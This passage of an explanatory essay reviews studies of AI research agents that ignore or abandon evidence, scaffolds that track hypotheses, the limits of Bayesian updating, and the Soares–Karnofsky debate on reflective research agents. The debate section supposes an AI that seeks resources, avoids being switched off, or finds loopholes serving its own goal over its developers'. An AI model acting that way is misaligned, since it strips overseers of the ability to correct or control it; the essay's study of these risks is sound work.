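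### Evidence that agents gathered and ignored

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required the agent to form hypotheses and test them. In one of these, the agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a sample. It could add chemicals, look for colour changes and do flame tests, but the sample was too small for it to try everything. A program calculated each result from real chemical data.

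The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two simple scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that passes a model's requests to its tools and returns the results. To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the records, using labels such as hypothesis, test, evidence and change of belief. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that the sample contained 619 records. The researchers compared the labels with human ones on 25 of these records and found 95.7% agreement.

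| What the agent did | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| Never changed a belief | 71% |
| Revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one record, an agent was identifying a molecule from its spectrum. The structure it proposed should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the structure anyway.

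Some of these figures look worse than they are. Agents ignored evidence more often in procedural tasks (82%) than in tasks that depended on testing hypotheses (60%), but they did best on the procedural ones. Ignoring a result therefore often did little harm. An agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise, and the 26% is a share of all the sampled records, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent.

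Still, the agents were unreliable on the tasks where revision mattered most. When identifying dissolved metals and unknown molecules, an agent had less than a 5% chance of succeeding six times out of six. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that even a correct answer is poorly justified if the agent ignored contrary evidence, because nobody can tell whether its approach will work on the next problem. This matters much more for a claim about a drug than for a proof that Lean can check.

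The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold. The researchers used separate quiz questions to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain, then built a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

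Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. This helped with the procedural tasks, but on the tasks that required testing hypotheses, the agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution. The researchers conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the problem. But both of their scaffolds were basic, and neither was designed to track which hypotheses the evidence supported, so the 1.5% is weak evidence of what a scaffold built for that purpose could do.

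### How people did on a similar task

Ding and Li (2025), in *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch*, compared ChatGPT-4 with people on a simplified version of a Nobel-winning discovery about how bacteria control the production of an enzyme that breaks down lactose. ChatGPT-4 had to work out what three genes do. One sends a chemical signal that stops production, another physically blocks it, and the third plays no part. ChatGPT-4 designed the experiments, and one of the researchers entered them into a simulated laboratory and reported the results back.

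A complete solution earned 4 points. ChatGPT-4 earned 1, and people who had done the same task in a 1997 study averaged 1.67, so most people didn't solve it either. The people proposed 14 hypotheses on average, compared with ChatGPT-4's five, but ran only about two more experiments. They also varied the amount of lactose to see whether anything surprising would happen, while ChatGPT-4 always used either none or 100 micrograms.

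Ding and Li report that ChatGPT-4 failed to notice anomalies in its results and wrongly believed that it had completely succeeded. They ran the task only twice, in April 2024, so their study provides little evidence about current models. People often fail to revise their beliefs too.

### Newer agents that gave up too soon

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions from two AI papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike its usual data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each question, plus separate credit for running experiments. The original researchers then graded its papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

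They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had completed large literature reviews, repaired faulty computing set-ups and run hundreds of experiments without help. Their opening hypotheses were also good, and similar to those of the original researchers.

But the agents dropped good hypotheses after weak tests. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches on small or artificially altered datasets and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a new approach. Instead it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original researchers called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

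Bayes' rule shows why the agent was wrong to abandon the approaches so quickly. Suppose a good method would fail a small test 60% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. If a method starts with a 50% chance of being good, failing the test lowers that chance to only 43%. The agent should have run a larger test before giving up.

AI reviewers that the agents consulted identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended accepting a draft. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results, and one agent caught a statistical error that would have reversed its main finding. An AI can apparently become more honest about a weak result without getting closer to a strong one, which casts doubt on the idea that truthfulness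 is enough for science.

A repeat of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures. The evidence is limited to five runs on two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Requiring the agents to submit a paper may also have encouraged them to write up a negative result. More recent models may do better, including Claude Opus 5.5, which chose experiments more efficiently than human experts in a separate test.

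These agents abandoned their hypotheses too easily, unlike Ríos-García's, which mostly kept theirs too long. Training a system to revise its hypotheses more often would therefore not be enough, because it also has to judge how much each result should count.

### Software that keeps track of beliefs

One way to help an agent revise its beliefs is the protocol described in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), which makes the agent record each hypothesis, its confidence in it, and the evidence behind every change in that confidence. In tests without the protocol, an agent that planned its work could still repeatedly form and test hypotheses, but it did not explicitly revise its beliefs without being prompted.

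In *EvoSCM* (2026), the agent instead expresses its beliefs as a causal model, which it tests and revises. This led to more accurate predictions from fewer experiments in three domains. Other AI models could also use the finished causal models.

The most detailed results come from *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), in which Yu, Feng and colleagues added a scaffold called EpiCompass to three existing models. EpiCompass keeps a tree of hypotheses and marks whether each experiment supports, contradicts or has no bearing on each one. The model then divides its confidence among the hypotheses. When it needs a new one, it writes four candidates and chooses among them based on how well they fit the evidence and how new they are. The agent must review the whole tree before it can submit an answer.

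In one of their benchmarks, an agent must work out laws of physics that the designers have altered, such as the law of gravity, so it cannot just recall the answer. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, EpiCompass raised the share of laws the agent got right from 46.6% to 60.9%. The baseline was one of the two kinds of scaffold that Ríos-García and colleagues had used.

| Type of error | Basic scaffold | EpiCompass |
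|---|---|---|
| Claims that the agent's own data do not support | 25.1% | 19.8% |
| Exploring too few kinds of hypothesis | 16.9% | 14.8% |
| Not revising a belief despite recognising contrary evidence | 15.7% | 9.5% |

The model was the same in both columns, so a scaffold can improve belief revision after all. But in the last row, the number fell only from about 38 to 23 of 243 runs. The agents also worked in simulated worlds, where a program can check any proposed law against every earlier result, which is rarely so easy for a hypothesis in biology.

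EpiCompass mostly adds statements, such as "experiment 7 contradicts this hypothesis". An assertion-only system could also produce these if people ran the experiments. EpiCompass helped least with widening the range of hypotheses the agent explored, which may be the harder problem.

### When the right theory is not on the list

A system can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs on evidence without being an agent. If it lowers the probability of a hypothesis from 80% to 10%, it has revised its beliefs in an important sense. But the rule only redistributes probability among the theories it is given.

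Take the earlier example of a chemical reaction that works 90% of the time under theory A and 10% of the time under theory B. Suppose the theories start out equally probable, and the reaction works in 12 of 20 attempts. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9, and each failure divides them by 9. With four more successes than failures, the odds are

9⁴ = 6,561 to 1

A system that considered only these two theories would be 99.98% sure of A. Yet if A were true, 12 or fewer successes would occur only about once in 2,400 sets of 20 attempts. It's more likely that both theories are wrong.

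The system could guard against this by reserving some probability for "neither". Suppose it gives that option 1%, splits the rest equally between A and B, and assumes that if neither is right, every number of successes from 0 to 20 is equally likely. After the 12 successes, the probability of "neither" rises from 1% to 73%. An assertion-only system can therefore discover and truthfully report that its list of theories is inadequate.

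It would still not know which theory was right. Perhaps the reaction needs a trace of water that only some batches contain. A theory that predicted success 60% of the time would make the 12 successes about 500 times as probable as A does, but the agent cannot use Bayes' rule to favour that theory until somebody proposes it. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem by including every theory a program can express, which no real system can do.

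In Scientist AI, the generator would propose new theories. Bisht and colleagues want AI research agents to do something similar by keeping a lasting network of hypotheses and observations, to which the software adds a new hypothesis when a result doesn't fit. The software can easily make room in the network for a new hypothesis, but a model still has to think of one.

They also ran an experiment that suggests consulting several models would not help much. They gave 12 models from four developers the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses extending each paper. A program scored how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between hypotheses from the same model and 0.64 between those from different developers. For the biology papers, the averages were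 0.76 and 0.69.

Another measure estimates how many distinct ideas a set of hypotheses contains. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model counted as about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models counted as only 3.6. In biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

Bisht and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on human preferences, which rewards familiar answers. Their results fit this explanation but don't rule out others, such as similar training data. The experiment doesn't show that AI is less original than people, since ten scientists who had just read the same paper might also suggest similar follow-up studies. But it is a good reason not to count agreement among several models as independent support for a hypothesis.

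*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) argues that AI is unlikely to produce sustained advances until people routinely direct it towards results that violate its expectations. If asked, an AI that only asserts truths could say which results it would least expect.

Bayes' rule also doesn't determine which question to work on or when to abandon a line of research. Those decisions depend on what a researcher is trying to achieve, and some safety researchers worry about giving an AI the ability to make them.

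### Whether important research requires a dangerous kind of reflection

In late 2022 two writers on AI risk, Nate Soares and Holden Karnofsky, debated whether an AI could do important alignment research without becoming dangerous. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, but much of the argument applies to any science. Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* summarises the exchange, and Soares reviewed the text.

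They imagined a very large language model trained to predict text and then trained a little further to imitate a particular researcher, called Alice. The model would first learn simple habits. For example, when Alice finishes studying one part of a neural network, she moves on to the next. Eventually it would have to predict what she does when she has studied every part and her plan has no next step.

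Soares thinks the model could predict this only by learning to do what Alice does. She asks what she is really trying to achieve, keeps her options open and removes obstacles. These habits are useful for almost any goal, and an AI that has them might also try to gain resources or avoid being switched off. He expects a model without them to produce work that looks like Alice's but makes no progress.

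He also expects the model to learn these habits more easily than it learns restraint. Alice's records contain many examples of her pursuing goals, but few of her choosing not to do something terrible that she could get away with. An AI tends to correct its mistakes in pursuing a goal because it notices that it is making no progress, but nothing similar corrects its mistakes about what it must not do. Reflection adds to the danger because an AI that keeps asking what it really wants may reach an answer its developers never intended. Soares was about 85% confident in this view.

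Karnofsky agreed such an outcome was possible but thought it much less likely. He could imagine a system that was "dumb in many ways" and not very reflective, yet did excellent alignment research. He also thought a realistic amount of training might teach an AI to avoid obviously terrible acts, which requires much less than sharing all human values.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied with an example from his own work. He had spent several weeks trying to prove that a certain probability distribution must have a particular form, and became convinced that it did not. He then had to ask why he had wanted the result and how else he could achieve that goal. He wrote that researchers do this constantly, whether they have lost an hour's work or several years'.

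Wentworth also explained how the same habit could become dangerous. Suppose people ask an AI to make systems that accept correction, and it finds that the task as they defined it is impossible. If it asks why it wanted to do this and looks for another way, it may find a loophole that serves its own goal but not theirs.

But Wentworth gave this argument less weight than Soares did, because they disagree about what slows research down. Soares thinks the hard part is noticing that an idea is wrong and letting go of it, while Wentworth thinks it is finding a good idea among an enormous number of possibilities, after which replacing the faulty one is fairly quick.

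The recent tests offer some support to both Soares and Wentworth. Many of Ríos-García's agents held on to wrong ideas, as Soares would expect of a system that can't do real research. Kirgis's agents gave up their ideas easily but found nothing better, which fits Wentworth's account. Neither study tested whether an agent that revises its beliefs well is more dangerous.

Other readers questioned how much reflection science needs. One noted that few top scientists seem to have done much philosophy or self-examination, and suggested that an AI could do ordinary, incremental science. Another replied that some top scientists are so unstable that giving them absolute power would be disastrous. A later review of the exchange partly sided with Soares, arguing that even purely mental work requires planning how to think about a problem. It warned that an imitation of a researcher good enough to be useful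 might be too good to be safe.

However, people could let an AI suggest new methods while reserving changes of goal for themselves. When a proof fails, a mathematician can tell an assertion-only system what she had hoped to get from the proof and ask what else would serve that purpose. The system answers with a statement, and she still decides the goal. Soares could object that a system able to answer such questions well must already have learned the habits he worries about. Even if he is wrong, this arrangement would be slow, because somebody has to return to the original purpose every time an idea fails.

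Karnofsky suggested that Soares should change his mind if an AI were the main contributor to an impressive alignment paper while still reasoning badly in other ways and showing little sign of reflection. Soares doubted they would agree on which papers counted. Kirgis's question about personas came partly from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, and the AI's paper on it scored 2 out of 6 and would not have qualified.
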